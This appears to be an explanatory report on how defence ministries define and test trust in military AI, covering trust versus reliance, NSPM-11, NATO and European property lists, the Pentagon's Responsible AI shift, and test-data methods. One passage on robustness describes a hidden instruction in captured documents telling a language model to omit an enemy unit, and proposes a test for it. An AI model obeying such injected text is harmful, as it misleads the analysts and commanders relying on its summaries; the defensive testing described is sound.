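# How militaries and governments establish trust in AI systems for defence and security use

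## What it means to trust a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, rank targets, advise commanders and steer weapons. Trusting such a system means being willing to depend on it when a mistake would have serious consequences. Whether people should trust it depends on its trustworthiness, the properties that would make relying on it reasonable even if nobody did.

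Defence ministries want AI systems that are trustworthy and users who trust them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives the Department of Defense's own count of 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, runs its work on the safety and trustworthiness of these systems under the name Responsible AI. It expects this work to make users less hesitant and so speed adoption. Officials therefore use "trust" to mean both a finding about a system and an attitude they want to produce in its users, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from failing to distinguish the two.

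### Trust, reliance and confidence

Research on trust in military AI draws heavily on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance, so an operator can trust an aid and still not have time to switch it on.

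People can also rely on a system they do not trust. For example, a soldier might guard a fuel depot with an acoustic detector for small drones. It has sounded the alarm for birds and a generator, and it once missed a drone passing overhead. She does not trust it, but she still runs for shelter whenever it sounds, because her unit has no radar and her own ears are worse at detecting drones. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust".

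Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. One influential test for that factor is whether failure would count as betrayal. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray them. By this strict definition, a soldier could only rely on a detector, and any betrayal would be by the people who built, tested and issued it. Writers on defence mostly use a looser sense, in which people can trust machines, but the strict one is a useful reminder that people are responsible for the equipment.

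Suppose engineers now test the detector and find that it picks up 95 of 100 small drones in still air but 40 of 100 in a strong wind, so its trustworthiness depends on the wind. A soldier with calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs in current conditions, would depend on it on calm nights and post a lookout when the wind rises. Her commander, forty kilometres away, has never heard the alarm and instead needs justified confidence, which rests on evidence and on an argument linking that evidence to actual use. The test report supplies the evidence, and the argument has to show that the wind, background noise and drones in the trial resembled those at the depot.

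Confidence can also be right by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the system better or worse at its job and seeing whether the trust changes. If another soldier trusts the detector because its screen looks expensive, secretly degrading the software would not change his trust, so his trust is unwarranted even if the detector is good. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that people always trust a system to do a particular thing in a particular context, an expectation they call a contract. Asking whether a soldier trusts the detector therefore requires specifying the task and conditions, such as hearing a quadcopter at 500 metres in the current wind.

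People in American defence circles increasingly speak of "justified confidence" rather than "trust". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, explains why. Aircrews accept a new aircraft because of seventy years' experience with the people who test aircraft, and they tend to see hardware as either trusted or not. AI testers have no such record, and users build confidence in an AI system gradually, task by task, in a process that never ends.

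The study's committee recommended a set of definitions from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that does research for the US government. On Tate's account a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- it dependably does its job well when people employ it correctly;
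- it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly;
- the people meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

The last condition makes the definition cover the human as well as the system. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom does not meet that condition, however well the car drives. Tate calls a system assured when the authorities who regulate its use have enough justified confidence in it to permit that use in specified contexts. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, similarly defines assurance as providing "a compelling case" for a system's trustworthiness.

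The evidence for such a case comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Developmental testing looks for faults and compares the system with its specification while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions.

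### Four kinds of system

People depend on different military AI systems for different things. Perception software finds and labels objects in sensor data. The best-known American example is the automated target recognition that came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Users of perception software depend on it to find the objects that are there and label them correctly.

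A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System is the leading case, and people often confuse it with the recognition software that feeds it. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pieced together how it works. The data company Palantir builds the platform, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark a possible target with a yellow box. When the user selects it, the software proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Analysts can check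 and correct the models' labels along the way.

The platform has spread quickly, and the US military used it in every regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as Croxton (2026) wrote in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps used it to match, with about 20 people, a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. According to CSIS, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Training has lagged behind adoption, and the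 US Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators in 2026. These figures show the system's reach and speed but not how often the targets were the right ones, which is what a commander who depends on it most needs to know.

Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition includes weapons whose operators can still step in. The Patriot air-defence missile has had an autonomous mode for decades, and the US Army judged it suitable for use against ballistic missiles under human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged (Razin and Alexander, 2024, *Developing AI Trust*). They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

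General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are the newest type of military AI. The Maven Smart System also includes them, and analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary language and request possible courses of action. Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, was being used this way when CSIS wrote its account in 2026. Palantir also supplies Maven Agent Studio, a tool for interactive assistants with their own data and tools. An AI agent in the full sense is a model with tools, memory and a goal, which carries out many steps without being instructed at each one. GAO found agentic AI among the military uses it examined. The idea of a contract is harder to apply to these general-purpose models. A tester can count a target recogniser's mistakes because it has one job, but a model that summarises a document, suggests a plan and then carries out part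 of it has no single job to test it against.

### Why defence is a hard setting

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, an essay on teams of people and machines, Wood (2026) treats war as the most difficult case for trust in AI, even though hospitals also depend on AI where mistakes can kill. In war, time is short, decisions about life and death are the norm, and soldiers often cannot ask anyone else for advice. No one can reverse a missile's effects the way a manufacturer can recall a car.

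A military system also has to expect an enemy to use camouflage and decoys and to try to corrupt its training data, whereas software that reads road signs faces few people who repaint them to fool it. Tactics change quickly during a conflict, and soldiers find new uses for their equipment, so a test result can become outdated even if the system hasn't changed.

Realistic data are scarce for a related reason. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that AI models in the field will meet conditions absent from their training data and will behave in unanticipated ways. Makers of self-driving cars deal with this by collecting data from whole fleets and feeding them back into the models. An air force at peace has no equivalent supply of combat data, and in war its forward units often lack the bandwidth to send back what they gather. For example, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq,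 Patriot was tested against aircraft with a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in any of those tests.

Secrecy restricts which AI systems a ministry can choose and what outsiders can check. The Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, which severely limits the language models available for it. Razin and Alexander write that even defence testers rarely have access to a system's code and model parameters.

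### Whose definition of trustworthy counts

An international standard quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026) defines the trustworthiness of AI as the ability to meet "stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders in a defence ministry expect different things. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) sets out three rival meanings of trustworthiness and argues that the choice among them will decide what the Pentagon buys. Plummer is a former US Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group.

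Engineers take trust to mean technical assurance, above all resistance to tampering. A ministry that followed them would spend on laboratory tests, secure infrastructure for testing models jointly with their makers, and independent checks by its own staff. Plummer expects the result to be secure but brittle, or never to reach the field. Lawyers and compliance officers mean that somebody can explain the system's output, that a human takes part in the decision, and that the system works with allies' systems. Plummer complains that spending on these aims mostly ensures that there is someone to blame. Operators mean that the system works when they need it and is easy to use. A ministry that followed them would buy good interfaces and large amounts of data from tactical missions, and would test repeatedly in the field with communications down.

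At the fuel depot, the engineer would play recordings to the detector to see whether an enemy could fool it. The lawyer would ask whether it keeps a log of its alarms. The soldier would want to try it in the rain with gloves on.

Plummer wants the operator's meaning to prevail and the others to serve it, partly because operators already hold a veto. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023), drawing on earlier research, notes that people work around an AI tool they distrust, or refuse to use it, however well it performs. Plummer lists precision targeting systems, logistics software and radios that soldiers left unused or that failed outside the laboratory. Operators also bear the risk, and they know conditions that no specification mentions. Yet Plummer says an AI programme can pass most of the Pentagon's major reviews without meaningful input from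 them. Plummer's remedy is a formal assessment of operators' trust before production or deployment, money for units to try out systems themselves, and a senior official with the power to settle conflicts between the three meanings.

People can trust a system that does not deserve it. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust and trustworthiness as "entirely disentangled", meaning that either can exist without the other and work on one need not improve the other. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the time and the means to stop the two engagements. Razin and Alexander attribute their failure to do so to training that had taught them to trust the system, rather than question it, when it reported something unusual. If asked beforehand, those crews would probably have said they trusted Patriot, so a test based on operators' trust would have passed the system. Experiments have also found misplaced trust,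 including one in which people in a mock emergency followed robots they had seen make dangerous mistakes. Vendors generally benefit from as much trust as possible, whether or not the product deserves it, and a test that rewards operators' confidence would give them another reason to spend on the interface.

Operators' trust also depends on the mission. Wood imagines a highly lethal drone that a regular unit fighting an equal enemy finds trustworthy but a peacekeeping force does not. One weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles but take no account of the civilians beside them, while another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A crew under fire could well prefer the weapon without restraint, but the legal officer, whom Plummer would place second, would have reason to object.

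Plummer proposes measuring operators' trust by asking whether the system performs when communications are poor, whether it lightens the mental load, whether a unit can connect it to its other equipment without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. These are good questions, but they concern trustworthiness, as operators would specify it, and a test team could answer all of them without asking anyone how they feel about the system. The proposal is therefore strong in having operators help write the requirements and run the trials, but weak in letting their confidence decide whether a programme advances.

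Tate would say that the three camps are answering different questions. A commander or acquisition official deciding whether to permit use needs assurance, while an operator deciding whether to act on a particular alarm needs appropriate reliance, which depends on training and interface design as well as test results. On this view, trust does not need a single definition. The camps still compete for money and test time, though, and Plummer's warning applies there that when the definitions conflict, institutions drift towards whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a review.

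### What testers can do about trust

Razin and Alexander apply these distinctions in their advice to the people who test US weapons. They advise testers to measure trust and trustworthiness separately and bring them into line, since simply trying to raise trust serves the vendor's interests. They divide trust into three types. Performance trust is the expectation that a system is competent, structural trust that it will keep to laws and norms, and affective trust that it supports the user's goal. Different audiences also need different evidence. Developmental testers need to see how the algorithm works, while operators need to know what the system is for and when it will work, and much less about how. The public may care most about whether the software is fair.

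Users do not begin to trust a system until it is right roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Even a system that is 93 per cent accurate can be accurate at something other than what the operator thinks it is doing. Once trust has formed, it can outlast plain evidence of failure, so testers need to observe operators using the system for long enough for trust to grow. Testers also need to return after the system is fielded, because models drift and developers update them.

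Measuring trustworthiness means examining the system, sometimes with access to its code, whereas measuring trust means examining people. Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for measuring trust, and their quality varies widely. Those that treat trust as a single factor can show whether a person trusts a system, and those that divide it into several factors can also show why. Short questionnaires suit use during a task, while long ones gather more data and fit better before or after it. Since a questionnaire captures only what people know about their own attitudes, Razin and Alexander recommend combining it with observation of behaviour and physiological measures.

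Measuring trust by behaviour alone would mislead in a different way. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers often count how many times people follow a machine's advice and use that one number to measure both how well calibrated their trust is and how appropriate their reliance is. The soldier at the fuel depot runs for shelter at every alarm, so she would get a perfect score even though she does not trust the detector at all.

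## The properties a system is required to have

Governments usually define a trustworthy AI system by listing the properties it must have. The newest American list is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum sets AI policy for the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum.

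The policy has four pillars. Adoption means introducing AI faster and removing barriers to its use. Adaptation means that agencies start from commercial or open-source products and build their own only where those are inadequate. Assurance concerns whether systems work, are secure and stay under the government's control. Accountability concerns civil liberties and the responsibility of commanders.

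Under the assurance pillar, every AI technology that agencies adopt must be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard "precise" in an essay in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The definitions of these four properties are short and clear, but none contains a number, so a tester would have to make many decisions before using them.

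### What a tester would have to measure

Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Someone must therefore write down what the system has to do, what counts as failure and which conditions apply. A target recogniser might be required to find 90 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight drone footage of open desert, with at most one false label an hour. The tester places vehicles in known positions, flies a drone over them and counts the misses and false labels.

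The software also has to be running. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper with annexes from the EU body that supports defence cooperation, gives a standard formula:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

A recogniser that runs for 95 hours on average before crashing, and takes 5 hours to restore, is available 95 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how many vehicles the recogniser finds while it is running.

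Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those outside the intended operating conditions. Testers introduce changes such as dust, dusk light, camouflage or a different camera, and record how far performance falls. The European Defence Agency suggests measuring delays and errors, introducing faults on purpose and simulating attacks. The White House does not specify which level of performance a system must maintain or in which circumstances. The European definition instead requires performance to hold up "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish.

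Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it is given. The concept suits general-purpose models better than single-purpose recognisers. A tester might ask a language model to plan a supply route with the least risk, then one that uses the least fuel, and check that the route changes in the right way. The tester would also need to check whether the model keeps to the new objective throughout a long task and whether setting that objective changes any other behaviour. These tests give only indirect evidence of "internal behavior", because a model can produce the right plan for the wrong reason. Examining it directly requires access to the model's parameters, which defence testers rarely get.

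The definition also doesn't specify whose objectives count. Nguyen takes it to mean "steerable to the commander's intent", but a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests is also steering it.

The American definition of controllability requires that people can monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and "take corrective action as needed". A tester could measure both abilities by planting faults during an exercise and recording how many the operators notice, how quickly they notice them, and whether their correction works before the fault does any harm. The European Defence Agency defines controllability as letting a human or another external agent intervene, so a system with an off switch but no means of monitoring it would meet the European definition and fail the American one.

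### A recogniser in the snow

Suppose a vehicle-recognition system finds 94 of 100 vehicles in the desert but only 30 of 100 in snow, where it also labels snow-covered farm machinery as rocket launchers. The operator can switch the system off with one click.

Whether the recogniser is reliable depends on the "given conditions". The same software is reliable if the specification covers only the desert, but not if it covers all weather. The European Defence Agency would judge it more harshly, because its measures of reliability include performance on data that differ somewhat from the training data, the ability to spot data that differ a lot, resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered, and whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An American and a European tester could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the recogniser is reliable.

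The definition of robustness needs a number for the required "level of performance". Without one, an official could pass a system that is plainly not robust to snow by setting the level at 30 per cent.

Controllability requires that an operator can detect a failure as well as switch the system off. When the recogniser misses vehicles, it displays nothing, so a snowfield with ten undetected tanks looks the same on screen as an empty one. The operator would learn of the failure only from another source, perhaps too late. Testing that the switch stops the software checks only the easier requirement. Switching off is also a poor correction if the unit has no analysts to take over the search.

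Steering doesn't solve the problem either, because it wouldn't make the recogniser better at recognising vehicles against snow. The operators might set it to look for launchers instead of trucks, or to label an object only when its confidence is very high. The second change would probably remove some false launcher detections but also cause it to miss more real launchers.

A warning that appears when the images look unlike the training data would help more. The recogniser would be no more robust, but the operator would know when to stop using it. The commander could then keep it within its operating envelope, the stated conditions in which testers have shown it works and units may use it. With this warning and a desert-only rule, the recogniser seems reasonable to depend on in the desert. A literal reading of the assurance pillar might still exclude it, because the pillar calls for all four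 properties in every system. The four properties work better as measurements to report, each with its conditions, than as pass-or-fail requirements.

The White House ordered further guidance that could supply some of the missing detail. A governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons were due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods by 3 October. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still awaiting the revised weapons directive in late July. It is now overdue, with no news of it by early December, so the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) apparently remains in force.

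Outsiders will find it harder to track the testing methods, because officials submit them to the White House for review and they are published only "where appropriate". Methods could therefore exist without being public. In October, GAO reported that the Pentagon's AI policy staff still planned to write new policy or adjust existing policy to match executive branch guidance.

### What the other lists add

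The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, for both combat and non-combat uses. *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated the principles at the time, gives their text. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Responsibility is a duty of staff, who must use judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. To be governable, a system must allow people to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

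NATO agreed six principles in 2021, and much of their wording is nearly the same as that of the Pentagon's 2020 principles. However, NATO makes lawfulness a separate principle. It also calls for testing of "safety, security, and robustness", where the Pentagon's text has "safety, security, and effectiveness". The Pentagon's principles do not use the word "robustness".

The European Defence Agency's annex is far longer, with 45 numbered properties, and it takes its definition of governability from NATO.

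| Property | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | European Defence Agency, 2025 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to intervene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Not by name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Ideological bias" only |
| Traceability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
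| Explainability | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steerability | No | No | No | Yes |

All four lists include reliability, security, the ability to intervene and human responsibility. They differ mainly on bias, traceability and explainability, which the newest American list covers little or not at all.

The European Defence Agency uses an international standard that defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. NATO mentions gender and ethnicity in particular. Suppose an image-recognition system wrongly labels men as armed more often when they wear one region's traditional dress. If few test images come from that region, the system's overall accuracy can still be high. Testers have to split the results by group to find the fault, and a requirement on bias gives them a reason to do so.

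Traceability means keeping track of a system's data and of events during its development, use and retirement. A record of the training images would have shown that none contained snow. Without that record, the ministry discovers the gap only if a tester happens to think of snow or a unit encounters it. Leaving traceability off the list therefore makes reliability harder to establish.

Explainability is the ability to explain how a system reached its output. The European Defence Agency proposes measuring it by how well the information provided answers a fixed set of questions. The Pentagon's 2020 text requires only that "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works. Engineers who understood the recogniser might satisfy this requirement even if the operator never learned why it had labelled a particular tractor a launcher.

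These documents also differ in how binding they are. NATO members commit to the six principles as a baseline that does not override national or international obligations. The alliance kept all six in its revised 2024 strategy, which also includes plans for a shared testing network. It applies the principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems, and a NATO review board is responsible for turning them into practical tools.

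The European Defence Agency offers its white paper as "food for thought". The paper's contributors come largely from defence companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, alongside defence ministries and universities. Its annex gives no way of measuring 14 of the 45 properties, including predictability and usability. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out five principles and a duty to consider bias, unpredictability and human control.

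Both the Pentagon's and NATO's principles tie reliability to "explicit, well-defined" uses and require testing within those uses. This suits target-recognition systems better than general-purpose language models, which have no single purpose. NSPM-11's definition of reliability refers to "given conditions" instead of well-defined uses, which makes it easier to apply to these models and easier to satisfy.

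### How the Pentagon redefined Responsible AI

Responsible AI originally meant putting the 2020 principles into practice. According to GAO, a 2022 plan divided that work into 64 lines of effort, including tools and processes for each stage of a system's life.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, published under the name of the Department of War (2026). Its passage on Responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", bars the Pentagon from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses" and requires it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

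Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI chief 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a primary criterion for buying models. Procurement officials had 180 days to start putting the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

The strategy does not repeal the 2020 principles, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But Hegseth also ordered the AI chief to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the older meaning remains but may not last. That meaning concerned how carefully the Pentagon builds, tests and uses a system, while the new conditions concern what the supplier has put into the model and the contract. Meeting both would not ensure that a model is accurate.

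Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Removing a supplier's restrictions also lets the law, rather than a company, determine what the armed forces may do. The argument for objectivity is that users need true answers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says the Biden memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", and cites a July 2025 order against federal use of models with ideological biases or social agendas.

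A Pentagon official gave a further reason in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This argument has some merit, because a model that refuses to analyse a photograph of a strike in the middle of an operation is an unreliable tool, and the ministry may not know beforehand which requests it will refuse.

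Critics worry about how much depends on the word "lawful". The AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen argues that the dispute did not settle who may set such limits: the company, the executive through its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress. He would give that power to Congress.

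The civil liberties group EPIC objects that the new presidential policy, NSPM-11, removed safeguards that went beyond general appeals to the law. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses, marked others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 has no equivalent. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, finds "more continuity than change" in the text and is more concerned about whether this administration will follow it.

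The strategy does not define "objectivity". A benchmark can compare a model's count of the bridges across a river with the true number. But experts may disagree about whether a border incident was a deliberate provocation, and the people who write the benchmark would have to pick an answer. Selecting models by that answer could introduce the kind of slant that the benchmark was meant to exclude.

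The objectivity requirement does not replace the 2020 principle on bias. A recogniser may mislabel men in traditional dress even though nobody tuned it to favour an ideology, so it could pass an objectivity test and still fail the 2020 principle.

Usage policies can also contain technical information. A supplier might forbid a use because its model is not good enough at the task, in which case deleting the clause would remove a warning. Before striking out a restriction, an official should at least find out why the supplier imposed it.

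### Where the properties conflict

Protecting a system from interference can also make it harder for its own side to stop it. The European Defence Agency lists controllability, which lets an outside agent intervene, alongside autonomy, which it defines as achieving goals "while operating independently of external control". It also lists self-protection against unintended interactions with third parties.

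If a drone accepts recall orders by radio, its crew can call it back, but the enemy can jam the receiver or deceive it with false orders. Removing the receiver would prevent both false and real recalls. Encryption can stop most forged orders but not jamming, so the design must specify what the drone does when it loses the radio link. If it turns back, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, the crew can no longer stop it. Testers need to know which behaviour the ministry chose, because the same behaviour is a success under one choice and a failure under the other.

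NATO says allies must guard their AI against interference, manipulation and sabotage, and must also be able to disengage or deactivate it, but it doesn't rank these requirements. The White House settles part of the question by barring suppliers from disabling or altering a fielded system without the government's approval. Nguyen also expects a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong". The two demands are compatible if the government can shut the system down itself and knows when to do so. But the supplier may be the first to see the fault and the only one able to repair it.

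Robustness can also conflict with steerability. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise captured documents, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to leave out a particular enemy unit. The model has to ignore that instruction to be robust, even though being steerable means following new instructions. It can be both only if it distinguishes the analyst's instructions from the enemy's, and neither definition covers who has the authority to steer. A useful test would be to give the model the same instruction twice, once from the analyst and once inside a document, and check that it obeys only the analyst.

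Traceability also conflicts with secrecy. The European Defence Agency acknowledges that military secrecy "often conflicts with the need for transparency" and proposes protocols that protect sensitive information while disclosing enough for accountability. A tester can learn from the training records that the data contains no snow, but an enemy could use the same records to decide when to move its tanks. A ministry can show such records only to cleared testers, but then the public has to trust the testers.

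Fast deployment also makes reliability harder to establish. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, while the 2020 principles call for testing across a system's entire life. Each new model may behave differently from the last, so testers would have about a month to find out which of their earlier results still apply.

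## What testing can show, and how much of it is needed

A test shows how a system behaved under the conditions tested, and anyone relying on it in other conditions has to infer how it will behave. This inference is fairly safe for aircraft and guns, because performance between two tested speeds or ranges usually lies between the two results. It is much less safe for machine learning, where software learns a task from examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. No theory predicts what a trained model will do between two tested inputs, and a tiny change in the input can change the output sharply. Developers also keep retraining the model. Test teams therefore have to gather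 evidence in stages, from the choice of training data until long after the system enters service.

### Setting the operating envelope

The first stage is to write down the system's tasks, the conditions it will operate in, and the errors users can tolerate. For an aircraft, the conditions, or envelope, might be a range of altitudes and speeds and a list of permissible weather. Performance changes gradually inside the envelope, with exceptions that engineers know about. For example, they expect trouble near the speed of sound, and they know that radio conversation becomes difficult as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

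Nobody can predict where most learned models will perform poorly. The Department of Defense warns that unacceptable performance may occur at scattered points throughout the operating envelope, not only at its edges. A vehicle recogniser might work well on average in desert daylight but miss trucks parked under netting when the sun is low. The envelope for such a system is best treated as a draft that testers narrow as they find failures.

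Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a contractor builds a detector for chemical weapons and earns a bonus for every simulated attack it catches. The contractor will then penalise missed attacks heavily in training and false alarms hardly at all, and the detector may sound so often that soldiers can't use it. The developers cannot work out the right balance by themselves, because it depends on how much harm a false alarm does to a unit in the field. The Department of Defense advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and what the contract rewards. It also suggests training several trial models with different penalties, so that commanders can see how many more false alarms come with each extra detection.

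### Holding back data

A model can do well on the data used to develop it but poorly on new data, so testers need data that was not used in development. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training set and adjust its settings using the validation set. After training, developers and testers both measure its performance on a shared test set. Testers then use an independent test set, which shares no examples with the others and which developers never see.

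Keeping that last set secret matters even when developers are honest. If they try fifty versions of a model on the same test images and keep the best, they are partly choosing the version that happens to suit those images, so its score will be too high even though the model never trained on them.

Developers commonly reserve 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, but the way they divide the data matters as much as the amount they reserve. Two frames taken a second apart by the same drone are almost identical. If developers assign frames at random, one may go into the training set and the other into the test set. The model will then seem better at recognising new trucks than it is, because it was trained on nearly the same picture. Developers can avoid this by putting all the frames from a flight in the same set.

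Test data can also be too unfamiliar. If they are completely different from the training data, the model fails and testers learn little about why, but a good score on data that closely resemble the training data reveals little about performance in new conditions. The independent test set should therefore mix familiar and new examples. Researchers are still developing ways to measure how similar the sets are. Testers also need to know whether the data match the conditions in which units will use the system. Measures of that are generally lacking, so the Department of Defense expects testers to rely on expert judgment until later tests produce results.

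The data need checking too. Labels may be wrong, an enemy may have planted corrupted examples, or one kind of object may appear too often. Testers call one result of such an excess "giraffing", after models trained on so many pictures of giraffes that they report giraffes in pictures without any. Synthetic images can fill gaps in the data, but a model may learn a pattern that exists only in those images.

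Testers can check all this only if the contract gives them access to the data. Standard clauses on "data" may not cover the training set, and clauses on "software" may not cover the model. A government team without rights to them has to judge the whole system by its outputs alone.

### What a component score means

In a component test, testers run the model by itself on examples held back from training and count the results. For a recogniser, the two most useful figures are recall, the share of real targets it finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. A recogniser can have excellent recall but poor precision, especially when targets are rare.

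Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 50 are enemy launchers. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On average it would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other objects | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

About 47 alerts are right and 100 are wrong, so an operator who acts on one has about a one in three chance of being right. The recogniser nevertheless classifies 99.0 per cent of objects correctly. A program that never raised an alert would find no launchers but would score 99.5 per cent on the same measure.

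Even if the recogniser found all 50 launchers, the share of alerts that are correct would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 83 per cent.

The mix of objects in the test matters for the same reason. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 other objects, this recogniser would give 475 correct alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 99 per cent. A commander who saw only that figure would expect almost every alert to be right. Testers should therefore report the proportion of targets in the test set and recalculate precision for the proportion expected in the field.

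Averages also hide rare, extreme errors. In ordinary statistics, very large errors are usually so rare that an average and a measure of spread describe the rest well enough. The errors of learned models often don't follow that pattern, so the Department of Defense wants average and worst-case performance reported separately and says the two may need different methods.

For Project Maven, the National Academies describe a system that one contractor built to test competing suppliers' models on data withheld from them. It cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, so suppliers could improve their models much faster. But the system measured each model's accuracy in isolation, and the committee found that such tools did not yet address whole systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures may not correlate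 directly with operational performance.

### Simulation and deliberate attack

Simulation lets testers try thousands of situations, including some too dangerous to stage. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed using simulation to measure performance across those situations and then running live tests to confirm that the real system behaves the same way at the extremes. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible".

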